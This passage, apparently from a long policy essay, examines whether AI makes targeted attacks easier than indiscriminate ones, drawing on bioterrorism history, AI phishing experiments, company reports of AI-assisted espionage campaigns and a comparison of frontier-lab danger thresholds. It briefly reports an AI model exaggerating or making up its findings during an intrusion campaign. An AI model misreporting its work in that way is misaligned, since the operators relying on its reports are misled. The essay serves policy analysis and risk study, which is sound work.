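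The last row describes a country where people with the motive try to acquire the ability, which Esvelt suspects happens. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed people with mail bombs in a campaign against industrial society, wrote of the "immense power of biotechnology", and Esvelt thinks a modern equivalent would probably study virology. If Esvelt is right, the danger is already higher than Amodei's argument implies, and AI would add proportionally less to it.

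The table assumes AI helps everyone equally. If it mainly helps people who already have scientific training, and they share the one-in-a-million rate in the first row, the country has one dangerous person instead of ten. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, published in early 2026, were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. They thought a disgruntled virologist was more likely to succeed than an untrained person if both used AI. A laboratory trial had just found that models from mid-2025 gave novices no significant help, though today's models are far more capable.

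Having both motive and ability also doesn't mean someone will attack. If each of the ten dangerous people had a 1% chance of trying in any given year, and one attempt in ten succeeded, the country would suffer one successful attack a century on average.

Amodei considers this the best objection to his own argument. A biological attack might infect the attacker. It doesn't fit the military fantasies of many violent people, and it might take months of patient work. It is also hard to aim at particular people, so the same lack of control that puts off governments may put off many murderers. Amodei replies that this is "very flimsy protection". Motives can change, some terrorists are patient, as the September 11 hijackers were, and a rare motive has to appear only once. He doesn't expect an attack as soon as one becomes widely possible, but thinks the risk is serious when added up over millions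 of people and a few years.

### How often motive and ability have coincided

Some evidence suggests that few people have both the skill to make a biological weapon and the desire to use one. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, according to Transformer, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history.

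This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most biologists lack the particular skills required. At the current rate, American universities would have awarded about 250,000 of these doctorates since 2001. If one in 100 recipients had the ability, that would be 2,500 people. Even if each of them had a one in 2,500 chance of also having the motive, there would be a 37% chance that none of them did. The absence of a mass attack is therefore compatible with the motive being 40 times as common among able people as the one in 100,000 assumed above.

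Studies of terrorists seem to suggest the opposite. Bergen and a colleague looked at 79 jihadists behind five major attacks and found that all the masterminds had university degrees. More than half of the 79 had attended university, and more than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject. Another study, of 335 terrorists with various ideologies, found that engineering was by far the most common subject among those who had attended university.

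Amodei answers that a difficult attack selects for capable people, since only they can succeed, however rare the motive is among them. This argument is correct but incomplete. Bergen's figures describe only terrorists, so they don't show whether educated people are more or less likely than others to become terrorists. Engineers also have different training from virologists. But the studies do show that extremist groups can recruit technically trained people, so a group may combine motive and ability even if few individuals have both.

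### What well-funded groups achieved

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was such a group. It had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, and it recruited scientists from among the country's best students. Seiichi Endo, a virologist by training, joined in 1987 and started the cult's biological weapons programme in 1990, but the programme failed. In March 1995 the cult attacked the crowded Tokyo subway with nerve gas, a chemical weapon, and killed 13 people by Bergen's count or 14 by Amodei's.

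Bergen's review, published in September 2026, finds the same pattern in later groups. Al-Qaeda's leaders met a nuclear scientist who had been dismissed from Pakistan's programme for his militant views, but the group never acquired a nuclear weapon. Its Iraqi branch added a toxic chemical to a series of bombs in 2006 and 2007. A CIA officer who led operations against the bombers told Bergen that the explosions, not the chemical, caused all the deaths.

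Islamic State, which grew out of that branch, had more resources than any of them. It had about 30,000 fighters, drew 40,000 recruits from around the world, and at its height taxed a population larger than New York City's. It worked on chemical weapons for years, but Bergen judges that they were not much more sophisticated than its predecessor's.

The anthrax letters required more expertise than the 2016 shooting at a nightclub in Orlando and killed fewer people, five compared with 49. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a leading biological weapons researcher for the American government, had sent the letters alone. The Orlando gunman had no training from any terrorist group.

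Unlike the successful cyberattacks, a failure such as Aum Shinrikyo's can give a lower limit on the capability required. The cult had money, scientists and no wish to spare strangers, and it still could not kill thousands. Doing so with chemical or biological weapons therefore probably required more capability than Aum had in 1995, even without the need to target particular people.

That limit applies only to those kinds of weapon. N(s) for thousands of deaths may be lower, since al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001 without them. Esvelt notes that the world has never faced a non-state group capable of killing millions by any means, so N(s) has evidently been very high at that scale. D(s) must be at least as high, but the record doesn't show how much higher, because none of these groups was trying to kill a million chosen people and spare the rest.

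Bergen's record also contains very few serious attempts to make a disease spread, so it is weaker evidence about pandemics than it may seem. Most of the weapons in it were chemical, and whoever sent the anthrax letters chose particular journalists and members of Congress as targets. A group's failure is informative only if the group tried hard, and terrorists generally prefer methods they already know to be reliable.

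### Is the past still a guide?

Bergen argues that the groups in his history failed because the barriers were high, and that AI and modern biology may lower them. He blames exaggerated fears of terrorists with such weapons for helping to take the United States into Iraq in 2003, but he considers the present warnings more credible, partly because they come from leaders of the AI industry instead of politicians. That reason is weak by itself, since companies also have an interest in making their products appear powerful.

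He has better evidence that terrorists are willing to use AI. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram and found that the group had used AI to plan attacks. None of this planning involved weapons of mass destruction.

If Aum and the others were held back by a lack of knowledge, an AI model that can supply it changes a great deal, but it changes less if they lacked organisation or patience. Batalis points out that there have been too few biological attacks to tell whether a lack of knowledge is what stops people.

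A record of few deaths is also poor evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If there were a 1% chance each year of an attack that killed ten million people, the expected toll would be 100,000 deaths a year, but there would still be a 78% chance of no such attack in 25 years. The small death tolls in Bergen's review show that mass killing was difficult for the groups that tried, but they don't show that the remaining risk is small enough to ignore.

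The heads of the largest AI companies signed a public letter asking American legislators to require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders, check customers and keep records. The letter appeared late on 3 June 2026, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The full text, in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), lists Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang of Meta as signatories. Esvelt also signed, as did Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*.

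The signatories write that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in their own fields. They call the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed", but see a real possibility that the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from bad actors will "meaningfully erode". This is more cautious than Amodei's essay. The signatories also say that the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI, so signing the letter is not evidence that someone expects AI to cause a biological attack.

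In private the same people seem to be more worried. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, from July 2026, reports that almost every AI leader its journalists ask names a deadly pathogen as the risk that worries them most, though the journalists describe it as plausible but not likely. They also cite the survey mentioned earlier, in which 272 experts put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 12%, even with efforts to prevent it. That figure covers much more than biology. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, and a cyberattack might cause that much damage without killing anyone.

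When one of the signatories wrote *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* for The Scientist, Congress was considering a screening law and California had its own bill. Screening makes it harder for people to make a biological weapon but mostly doesn't change whether they want to. The fear of being traced might discourage some people, though probably not Esvelt's zealots.

The example of the invented country suggests that such measures do the most good early. When the expected number of people with both motive and ability is 0.1, halving the number of able people cuts the chance that anyone has both from about 10% to 5%. Once the expected number reaches ten, the same measure cuts that chance only from nearly 100% to about 99%.

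## How AI changes the cost of choosing targets

The extra capability that targeting requires, D(s) − N(s), depends partly on the attacker's tools. Identifying people, telling enemies from strangers and deciding whether to go ahead are largely information tasks, which AI is good at. AI might therefore reduce the capability needed for discriminating harm more than the capability needed for indiscriminate harm. If so, the strong version of the claim could stop being true in fields where it used to hold.

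The weak version would survive, because it doesn't depend on the attacker's tools. AI can narrow the gap but can't reverse it.

Suppose that causing a certain harm takes 10 units of capability, so N(s) is 10, and directing it at chosen targets takes another 90, so D(s) is 100. If AI removes nine-tenths of the targeting work and nothing else, D(s) falls to 19 and N(s) stays at 10. Somebody with 20 units, who could previously cause only indiscriminate harm, can now choose targets too. If AI instead removes nine-tenths of all the work, D(s) falls to 10 and N(s) to 1. The gap shrinks from 90 units to 9, but somebody with 5 units, who could previously do neither, can now cause indiscriminate harm and still can't choose targets. So evidence that AI has made targeting easier isn't enough to show that it helps discriminating attackers more than indiscriminate ones.

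### The 2018 prediction

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) predicted that attacks would become more finely targeted. Its 26 authors, including Dario Amodei, considered only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years. Attackers often want to hit only people with certain properties, such as wealth or membership of a political group, but selecting them carefully takes labour, which limits the number of attacks. The authors expected AI to make this trade-off "less relevant", because a system that can identify one target can identify many more with little extra work. For example, a face recognition system can watch many camera feeds for far less than human analysts would cost.

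One sign to look for, according to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, is a rise in spear phishing (phishing with messages tailored to the recipient) relative to other phishing. The report's other example is a swarm of drones that uses facial recognition to kill particular members of a crowd, in place of less finely targeted violence.

But Brundage and colleagues also expected that cheap spear phishing might make attackers "less discriminate in their choice of targets". The two predictions are compatible, because tailoring a message doesn't require choosing a victim. An attacker can send a million people a million different emails without selecting any of them. Tailoring helps with reaching a person, only one of the three targeting tasks, so a rise in spear phishing would be poor evidence that attackers had become more selective.

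Nobody seems to know whether spear phishing has become a larger share of all phishing. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) points out that industry figures can't reliably show the trend, because some reports count complaints to the FBI and others count confirmed breaches.

We have better evidence about how criminals use AI to write emails. Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda estimated that by April 2025 AI had written at least 51% of the spam in their sample. For business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a colleague or supplier to get money, the figure was about 14%. If attackers wanted AI mainly for targeting, we might expect the opposite pattern. The lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mostly using AI to improve the quality of their emails "rather than altering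 attack strategies". However, the researchers examined only the text of emails, so they would have missed any attacker who used AI to decide whom to write to.

### Replacing a worm's crude rules

WannaCry was a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one computer to another, and it locked files wherever it could. Other criminal programs select their victims, but by very simple rules. For instance, certain Russian groups spare computers that have a Russian-language keyboard installed.

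Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, suggests that reliable AI agents could replace such rules with finer decisions about whether to attack a given victim. An agent might also decide what to do after entering a network and seeing what was there. That would matter most on isolated networks, where an attacker can't send it instructions. An attack using a capable enough agent might need much less preparation than Stuxnet did.

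Lohn thinks this could reduce the scale of attacks, since the agent would leave more bystanders alone. It could also make attacks harder to discover, because investigators often first learn of a malicious program when it is found on systems its creators had no interest in.

Lohn calls all the assessments in the paper preliminary, and doubts that AI would be much better than existing methods at finding vulnerable and lucrative targets, because criminals can already scan the whole internet. An agent could also make mistakes, and if thousands of copies made the same one, the attack might do as much unintended damage as an ordinary worm.

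### What the phishing experiments measured

*Devising and Detecting Phishing*, a 2023 paper, had argued that AI was narrowing the cost difference between generic and tailored phishing, so attackers would increasingly prefer the tailored kind. The largest test so far is by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They sent harmless phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university during its security training. For some recipients, AI models gathered public information about the person and wrote an individual email. Others received a generic message, and a researcher wrote individual emails to 100 people. The share who clicked on the link was:

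| Who wrote the email | Generic | Personalised |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 4.1% | 24.2% |
| AI | 3.7% | 10.0% |

The AI emails got fewer clicks than the researcher's, but they were much cheaper. Each AI email took about 45 seconds of computing and cost about three cents. Each of the researcher's took seven minutes, which would cost about 85 cents at the American minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. That works out to about 30 cents per click with AI and $3.50 without it. AI could save almost nothing on generic emails, because a generic email only has to be written once. In this experiment, AI lowered the cost of tailored attacks far more than the cost of untailored ones, as the counter-position predicts.

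The personalised AI emails got nearly three times as many clicks as the generic ones, which overstates the benefit of personalisation because everyone who received a personalised email had public information online, while most recipients of the generic emails did not. As a check, Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to about 600 people who did have public information. About 7% of them clicked on the AI's generic message and 5% on the human-written one. Compared with this group, personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.5 to 2. For the third of recipients with the most public information, it made almost no difference, with 6.3% clicking on the personalised email and between 5% and 6% on the generic ones.

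Three cents per email is also a lot for a mass attack. In Herley's spam example, personalising was profitable only if it added no more than two or three thousandths of a cent to the cost of each email, so the AI was at least a thousand times too expensive. At the university, each additional click cost between about 60 and 95 cents. A criminal trying to get into a large organisation may be happy to pay that, but a mass spammer couldn't afford it.

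An attacker targeting one particular person would save only 82 cents by using the AI, and the chance of a click would fall from 24% to 10%. The AI was most useful to an attacker who would accept any of several thousand employees as a victim. Czybik and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, and expect the method to appeal to criminals "seeking broad success rather than highly targeted attacks".

The AI's disadvantage may already have disappeared. The models in the experiment were small enough to run on the researchers' own hardware, and today's best models are far more capable. In an earlier experiment with 101 volunteers, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, used stronger models and found no difference between AI and human experts. They randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups:

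- 12% clicked on an ordinary phishing email;
- 54% clicked on an email by human experts;
- 54% clicked on an email that AI had researched and written by itself;
- 56% clicked on an AI email that a person had helped with.

Each group had only about 25 people, so the difference between 54% and 56% is less than one person. The AI's profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases, but the volunteers had told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, which made it easier for the AI to find the right person. An attacker starting with only a common name would probably do worse.

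The AI did no better than the experts, which is surprising because it wrote to each person about that person's own work, while the experts sent one email to their whole group. Apart from including each recipient's name, the experts tailored their email only to the fact that the recipients were students or researchers. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, a 2024 study at another large university, found that 40 of 227 people clicked on an AI-written email about something timely, compared with one of 216 for a common type of phishing email. Much of the benefit of tailoring may therefore come from knowing which organisation or profession somebody belongs to. Attackers could already target people by organisation or profession at low cost before AI.

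Francia and colleagues showed 180 American workers simulated emails at four levels of personalisation and collected 1,436 ratings. Each added level made the emails only 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale, but the odds that participants would say they'd click roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. Incorrect details made people suspicious. The participants knew the emails were fake, so their answers may not predict what they would do at work. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports another user study, in which AI wrote emails using people's public social media data. Participants in that study also found the better-personalised emails less suspicious.

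All these experiments measured how well an email worked on people the researchers had already chosen. None tested whether AI could choose whom to attack, or confine the damage after someone clicked.

### AI-run campaigns against chosen organisations

Threat reports from AI companies cover a larger part of an attack, but they have no comparison group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work.

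People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from research to attack. The AI therefore saved labour mostly on reaching the targets and very little on identifying them. It did sort stolen data by its likely value to an intelligence service, which is a kind of selection. But it sometimes exaggerated or made up its findings, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly connected with Ukraine, diplomacy or military drones. Anthropic links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the group behind the SolarWinds operation.

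To find people connected with Ukraine, this group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, then used information about the guests to single out individuals. It also stole more than 300,000 identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Even a discriminating attack may harm the privacy of bystanders, because identifying a few people can involve first collecting data on many more.

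In spring 2026, a lone French-speaking activist attacked 42 political parties, media outlets, think tanks and related organisations, and got into at least 14. According to Anthropic, campaigns of this kind would have needed many skilled operators only a year earlier. If that is right, D(s) has fallen sharply for the theft of political data. But the activist failed to get into as many as two-thirds of the targets, so an attacker who needed access to one particular organisation could easily have failed.

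The activist also built a website where anyone could look up people affiliated with a political movement by name. It combined newly stolen records with tens of millions of rows of data, much of it from older breaches. Once the activist had identified these people, others could use the results without AI or any technical skill, much as WannaCry's creators could reuse leaked NSA code instead of developing their own exploit. Someone who already had the means to hurt a supporter of the movement would now find it easier to choose one.

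Other criminals described in the same report used AI to attack whoever had left something exposed. Associates of a group called ShinyHunters breached one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. Anthropic observes that people are still heavily involved in selecting targets, and that cheaper attacks make "previously marginal targets viable" and encourage attackers to increase their volume. British and Japanese authorities saw a rise in attacks in autumn 2026 that fits this description.

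AI has therefore reduced the effort both kinds of attack require, but we can't tell from these cases which reduction was larger. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, and it sees only what people do with its own models. No one knows how well the same attackers would have done without AI.

### Sparing bystanders or recruiting attackers

If choosing targets becomes much easier, some attackers will probably do less unintended damage. A spy doesn't want thousands of infected computers that might expose the operation, and a criminal gang may want to avoid hospitals whose closure would bring the police. The argument for precise weapons is similar and has the same weakness, which is that it applies only to attackers who would rather spare people.

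If AI made targets easier to choose, attacks could also become acceptable to people who had held back. Lohn notes that governments restrain their cyberattacks partly for fear of retaliation, and that even criminals backed by a friendly government probably recognise limits to its patience. If AI made fewer errors than human operators, a government might authorise an attack that it would not have trusted people to carry out. AI might need to be more reliable than people for this, and it would also have to judge how a foreign government would react, which Lohn expects it to find difficult. Fear of escalation has not always prevented attacks, as WannaCry and NotPetya showed.

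Brundage and colleagues add a psychological reason. Somebody who sends an autonomous weapon to kill a particular person doesn't have to be there or look at the victim, and may be harder to trace. People who couldn't bring themselves to murder someone in person, or who feared arrest, might be more willing to kill this way.

A terrorist who wants to hurt as many people as possible has none of this restraint. Lohn thinks terrorists have so far lacked the skill for damaging cyberattacks. They would gain more from AI that made attacks easier to carry out than from AI that helped them choose victims.

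The two effects could occur together, and the total harm would then depend on their relative size. If ten attacks a year each harmed one intended victim and 99 bystanders, they would harm 1,000 people in all. If better targeting then reduced the bystanders to nine per attack, the number of attacks would have to rise more than tenfold before total harm exceeded its old level. A fivefold rise would halve the total to 500 but increase the number of intended victims from 10 to 50. The public as a whole would be safer, but the journalists, officials or dissidents whom attackers most want to reach would be in much greater danger.

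To tell these effects apart, researchers would need to count attacks and victims separately over several years, and to distinguish intended victims from bystanders. If easier target selection mainly spares bystanders, established groups should do less unintended damage per attack after they adopt AI, without attacking much more often. If it mainly removes a deterrent, targeted attacks should start to come from governments and groups that already had the means but had not used them. Attacks by those who previously lacked the means would instead be evidence that AI had made the whole attack easier.

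The public statistics don't make these distinctions. Japan's regulator, for example, counts reports of breaches whether or not the attacker wanted that company's data in particular. Better counts would still have a bias that is hard to remove, because if Lohn is right that discriminating attacks leave fewer stray infections for investigators to find, more of them will go unnoticed. If recorded bystander harm fell and recorded attacks did not rise, AI might have made attackers more careful, or many new attackers might have gone undetected.

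## What the written thresholds count as dangerous

AI companies define their danger thresholds mainly by how severe a harm would be and who could cause it with a model's help. None of the misuse thresholds that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had in force in late 2026 depended on whether the attacker can choose the victims. But a company can still set a threshold too high to cover indiscriminate attackers, for instance by counting only attacks on well-defended targets.

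### The current texts

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI has promised to change its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Its August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), gives two reasons. An upcoming model might have reached the framework's top cyber threshold, and an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had exposed weaknesses in how OpenAI contained its models during research.

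Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety document, most of which dated from 2023. The changes OpenAI described concern how it monitors, aligns and contains its own models. It did not say that it would change which attacks count as dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, still used the old levels, High and Critical.

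OpenAI has a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its severity floor is much lower than that of the company's own policy. OpenAI (2026) said when it published the document in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

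The table compares the thresholds for misuse by people. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Text | How severe the harm must be | Who the attacker is | How hard the target is | Does the choice of victims matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | "Catastrophic", with no number | People with basic technical training (known weapons); well-funded expert teams (new weapons) | Not specified; no cyber threshold | No |
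| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | "Severe", with a lower "significant" level for CBRN; no numbers | People with low to medium resources (CBRN); anyone (cyber) | Not specified | No |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Novices (known weapons); experts (new weapons); anyone (cyber) | "Reasonably hardened" in one part of High cyber; "hardened" throughout Critical cyber | No |
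| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, for California and the EU | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion, in a single incident | As above, but small organisations for the middle cyber tier | As above | No |

### Beginners and known weapons

A model reaches OpenAI's lower biological threshold, High, if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and the help counts only if it lets the person do more than they could with the tools of 2021. Anthropic's first threshold concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, who could use a model to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it. Google's threshold concerns people with low to medium resources.

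These biological thresholds cover indiscriminate attacks. They don't require a new weapon, a skilled attacker or any control over who falls ill. A company that applied them faithfully would not wait until a model could help someone infect chosen people and spare the rest.

A novice threshold can still come late for a different reason. Novices can do less alone, so the model has to supply more. Suppose making a certain weapon takes 100 units of capability, a novice has 30, a trained virologist has 90, and the model's contribution adds to the person's own. The model then needs to supply 70 units for the novice but only 10 for the virologist, so as models improved, they would become dangerous in the virologist's hands first.

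OpenAI's biological thresholds don't name the case of an expert who uses a model to make a known weapon. That case falls between High and Critical. Critical, the higher threshold, covers an expert who uses a model to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or a model that can carry out the whole process without people. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI puts a model that "lowers barriers to experts" in the lowest of three tiers.

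Anthropic leaves a similar gap. Its second threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs developing new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The model would have to replace the kind of world-leading specialist the team would otherwise need to recruit, and there may be only a few hundred such people. A disgruntled virologist working alone on a known disease fits neither of Anthropic's descriptions well. Google's threshold covers this case better because it refers to the attacker's resources rather than skill. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed thought such a virologist was more likely to succeed than a novice.

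There are sensible reasons to start with novices anyway. Novices far outnumber experts, and in the earlier example of an invented country, nearly all the new danger came from people who had only just become able to do harm. Some experts may not need help with a known weapon, in which case the model adds nothing. A threshold for experts would also restrict more ordinary research, because biology models are largely meant to help trained biologists. Still, models may not become dangerous in the hands of novices before experts, even though the thresholds appear in that order.

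The companies also differ on how much harm a weapon must be able to do. OpenAI's High threshold refers only to known threats and has no minimum number of deaths, so a chemical attack that killed a dozen people might count. Anthropic's threshold requires a weapon with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and the company generally uses "catastrophic" for things like existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Taken literally, that standard would exclude an attack like Aum Shinrikyo's on the Tokyo subway. Anthropic says it uses the word in its plain sense, which leaves room for judgement.

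In April 2026 Google added a lower level for CBRN attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". Its requirements are lighter than those of the main threshold. Google must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards, but it doesn't have to add a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google is the only one of the three companies whose own policy has a separate misuse level for less severe harm. It doesn't quantify "significant" or "severe", so outsiders can't tell how far apart the two levels are.

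### Hardened targets and attack volume

The hardness of the target matters most in OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets when given only a goal. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's announcement that the Astra model has reached this level, paraphrases the test as exploiting unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step.

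Both ways of reaching Critical require a well-defended target and something new. WannaCry needed neither, because it exploited a known flaw in computers that lacked the available fix. A model that could produce another WannaCry, but nothing harder, would not reach that level.

Hardness and discrimination are different, since someone who could break into many hardened systems might disable them all without caring whose they were. But requiring a hardened target leaves out attackers who take whatever is easy, and the freedom to do so is the main advantage of not having a fixed target. An attacker who doesn't care who suffers doesn't need the capability described in the Critical threshold, as long as poorly defended systems offer enough opportunity for harm.

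Whether OpenAI's Critical threshold is right to focus on hardened systems depends on the severity of the harm. NotPetya did about $10 billion of damage, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions. Nobody has shown that an attack on neglected systems alone could do that much damage. If one could, a model might enable severe harm well before it reached Critical. Otherwise, N(s), the capability needed for indiscriminate harm, is high at that severity, and the focus on hardened systems is correct.

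OpenAI's High threshold for cyber is broader. A model reaches it if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. The word "including" suggests that hardened targets are an example and that a model could also qualify by making attacks on neglected systems take much less work.

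OpenAI associates High with the danger that a model might upset the balance between attackers and defenders by "scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks". Such scaling requires neither a new method nor an important target. Herley's Carl works this way, making money by attacking more people rather than by choosing them better. The NCSC saw something similar in autumn 2026, when attackers exploited familiar weaknesses faster. OpenAI's cyber thresholds therefore cover indiscriminate attackers, but only at the lower level.

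OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards before the company releases a model at High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model that enabled only simple attacks could stay at High however much total damage those attacks did.

The lower boundary of High is also unclear. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI describes its middle cyber tier in nearly the same words as High. The lowest tier includes a model that gives real technical help to attacks using known methods, such as a coordinated campaign against several organisations. Whether such a model belongs in the lowest or the middle tier depends on whether it helps the campaign or removes something that was limiting it. That is a matter of degree, and OpenAI gives no figure for how much faster or cheaper the attacks would have to become.

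A model reaches Google's cyber threshold if it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Attacks on poorly defended systems count if they do enough damage, because the threshold doesn't depend on how well defended the target is. Google sets its thresholds by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then working out "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to do so.

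That is almost the definition of N(s). If Google's analysts considered indiscriminate attacks, the threshold should be the capability required for the easiest attack. It would be higher if they considered only attacks on chosen and well-defended targets. The framework does not list the scenarios they used, so readers can't check which attacks they considered.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, so no level of skill at helping people carry out cyberattacks obliges the company to strengthen its safeguards under the policy. Anthropic does investigate cyber misuse of its models and publish what it finds, as it did with the activist who attacked 42 political organisations.

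### No threshold for autonomous weapons

None of the three companies has a threshold for autonomous weapons. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It is also studying five areas that don't yet meet its criteria for tracking, which are nuclear and radiological weapons and a model's ability to act alone, copy itself, hide what it can do or undermine safeguards. Neither list includes weapons that select and attack people.

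Anthropic comes closest, with one threshold for models that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, excellent research teams in fields where rapid progress might threaten international security. Its examples include robotics and weapons development, but its tests for this threshold currently cover only AI research. A model that helped a small group adapt existing drones to attack without a pilot might already be dangerous, even though it would fall far short of replacing a top research team.

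In OpenAI's legal framework, loss of control means that people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The category includes autonomous conduct by a model that would count as murder or assault if a human did it. It would not include a weapon that did exactly what its owner wanted, even if it killed hundreds of people.

The companies don't explain the omission in these documents. They could reasonably argue that a general-purpose model contributes only part of such a weapon and that, as critics of the drone argument pointed out, someone still has to build or buy the drones. This supports giving the threshold a high severity floor more than it supports having no threshold, because mass production for armies could reduce the cost of the hardware while AI reduced the cost of the software.

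### The "net new" test

OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which areas to track, and an area must meet all of them. There must be a plausible way for frontier AI to enable the harm, and tests must be able to measure the relevant capabilities. The harm must be severe, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it with tools such as those available in 2021 unless they also had frontier AI.

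Even familiar kinds of attack can meet the last criterion, because OpenAI specifies that the outcome must be impossible without frontier AI "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". People have been robbing banks electronically for years, but a robbery by someone with no technical skill, or one that cost almost nothing, could still be new. The test therefore does not rule out simple, indiscriminate attacks if AI enables people to carry them out who previously could not.

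The "net new" criterion seems to leave out cases where AI makes an attacker more likely to succeed at something already possible. Suppose a group has a 2% chance of carrying out an attack that would kill 3,000 people, and AI raises the chance to 10% without changing the attack's scale or cost. Expected deaths per attempt rise from 60 to 300. On a strict reading, this isn't net new, because the group could already have caused the same outcome. The extra 240 deaths would count under Google's phrase "additional expected harm" and under the measure proposed in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*.

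OpenAI might not apply its test so strictly. It describes the danger at its High biological threshold as a rise in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks, which concerns probability rather than novelty. But biology has already passed the test, so the strict reading would matter for areas that OpenAI has not chosen to track, since an area that fails any of the five criteria never gets a threshold.

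Conventional attacks, meaning those that use ordinary weapons, are the most important example. If someone can already hurt strangers at random by simple means, N(s) is low at modest severity and AI may add little. It would then be sensible to leave such attacks out, because restricting a model can't prevent harm that would have happened without it. But if AI made conventional attacks even slightly more frequent or more deadly, AI would have caused the extra harm, and the victims would suffer just as much as the victims of a new kind of attack. Whether the outcome is new is therefore only a rough guide to how much harm AI adds.

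The fixed date in OpenAI's test is useful because small gains add up across releases. If OpenAI compared each model only with the one before, and each made a novice 20% more capable, no release would look especially dangerous. But after eight releases, the novice would be 4.3 times as capable as at the start. Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline for its threshold on new weapons, and Google compares its models with a world without generative AI.

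Google does relax the comparison later, when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. It may then take into account that other companies have released equally capable models with weaker safeguards, so that its own release would add little risk. This reasoning is fair for one company, but if several companies follow it at the same time, their models may together add a lot of risk even if each adds little.

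### What the severity floors leave out

In its own policy, OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. That means at least about 2,000 people or $200 billion. In its legal framework, OpenAI includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The policy's minimum is therefore roughly 40 times higher for people, even though it counts grave injuries as well as deaths, and 200 times higher for money.

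NotPetya caused about ten times the loss needed to reach the lower floor, if lost business counts, but fell far below the higher one. On the highest estimates, WannaCry also passes the lower floor. The Orlando nightclub shooting, which killed 49 victims, falls just below the lower floor.

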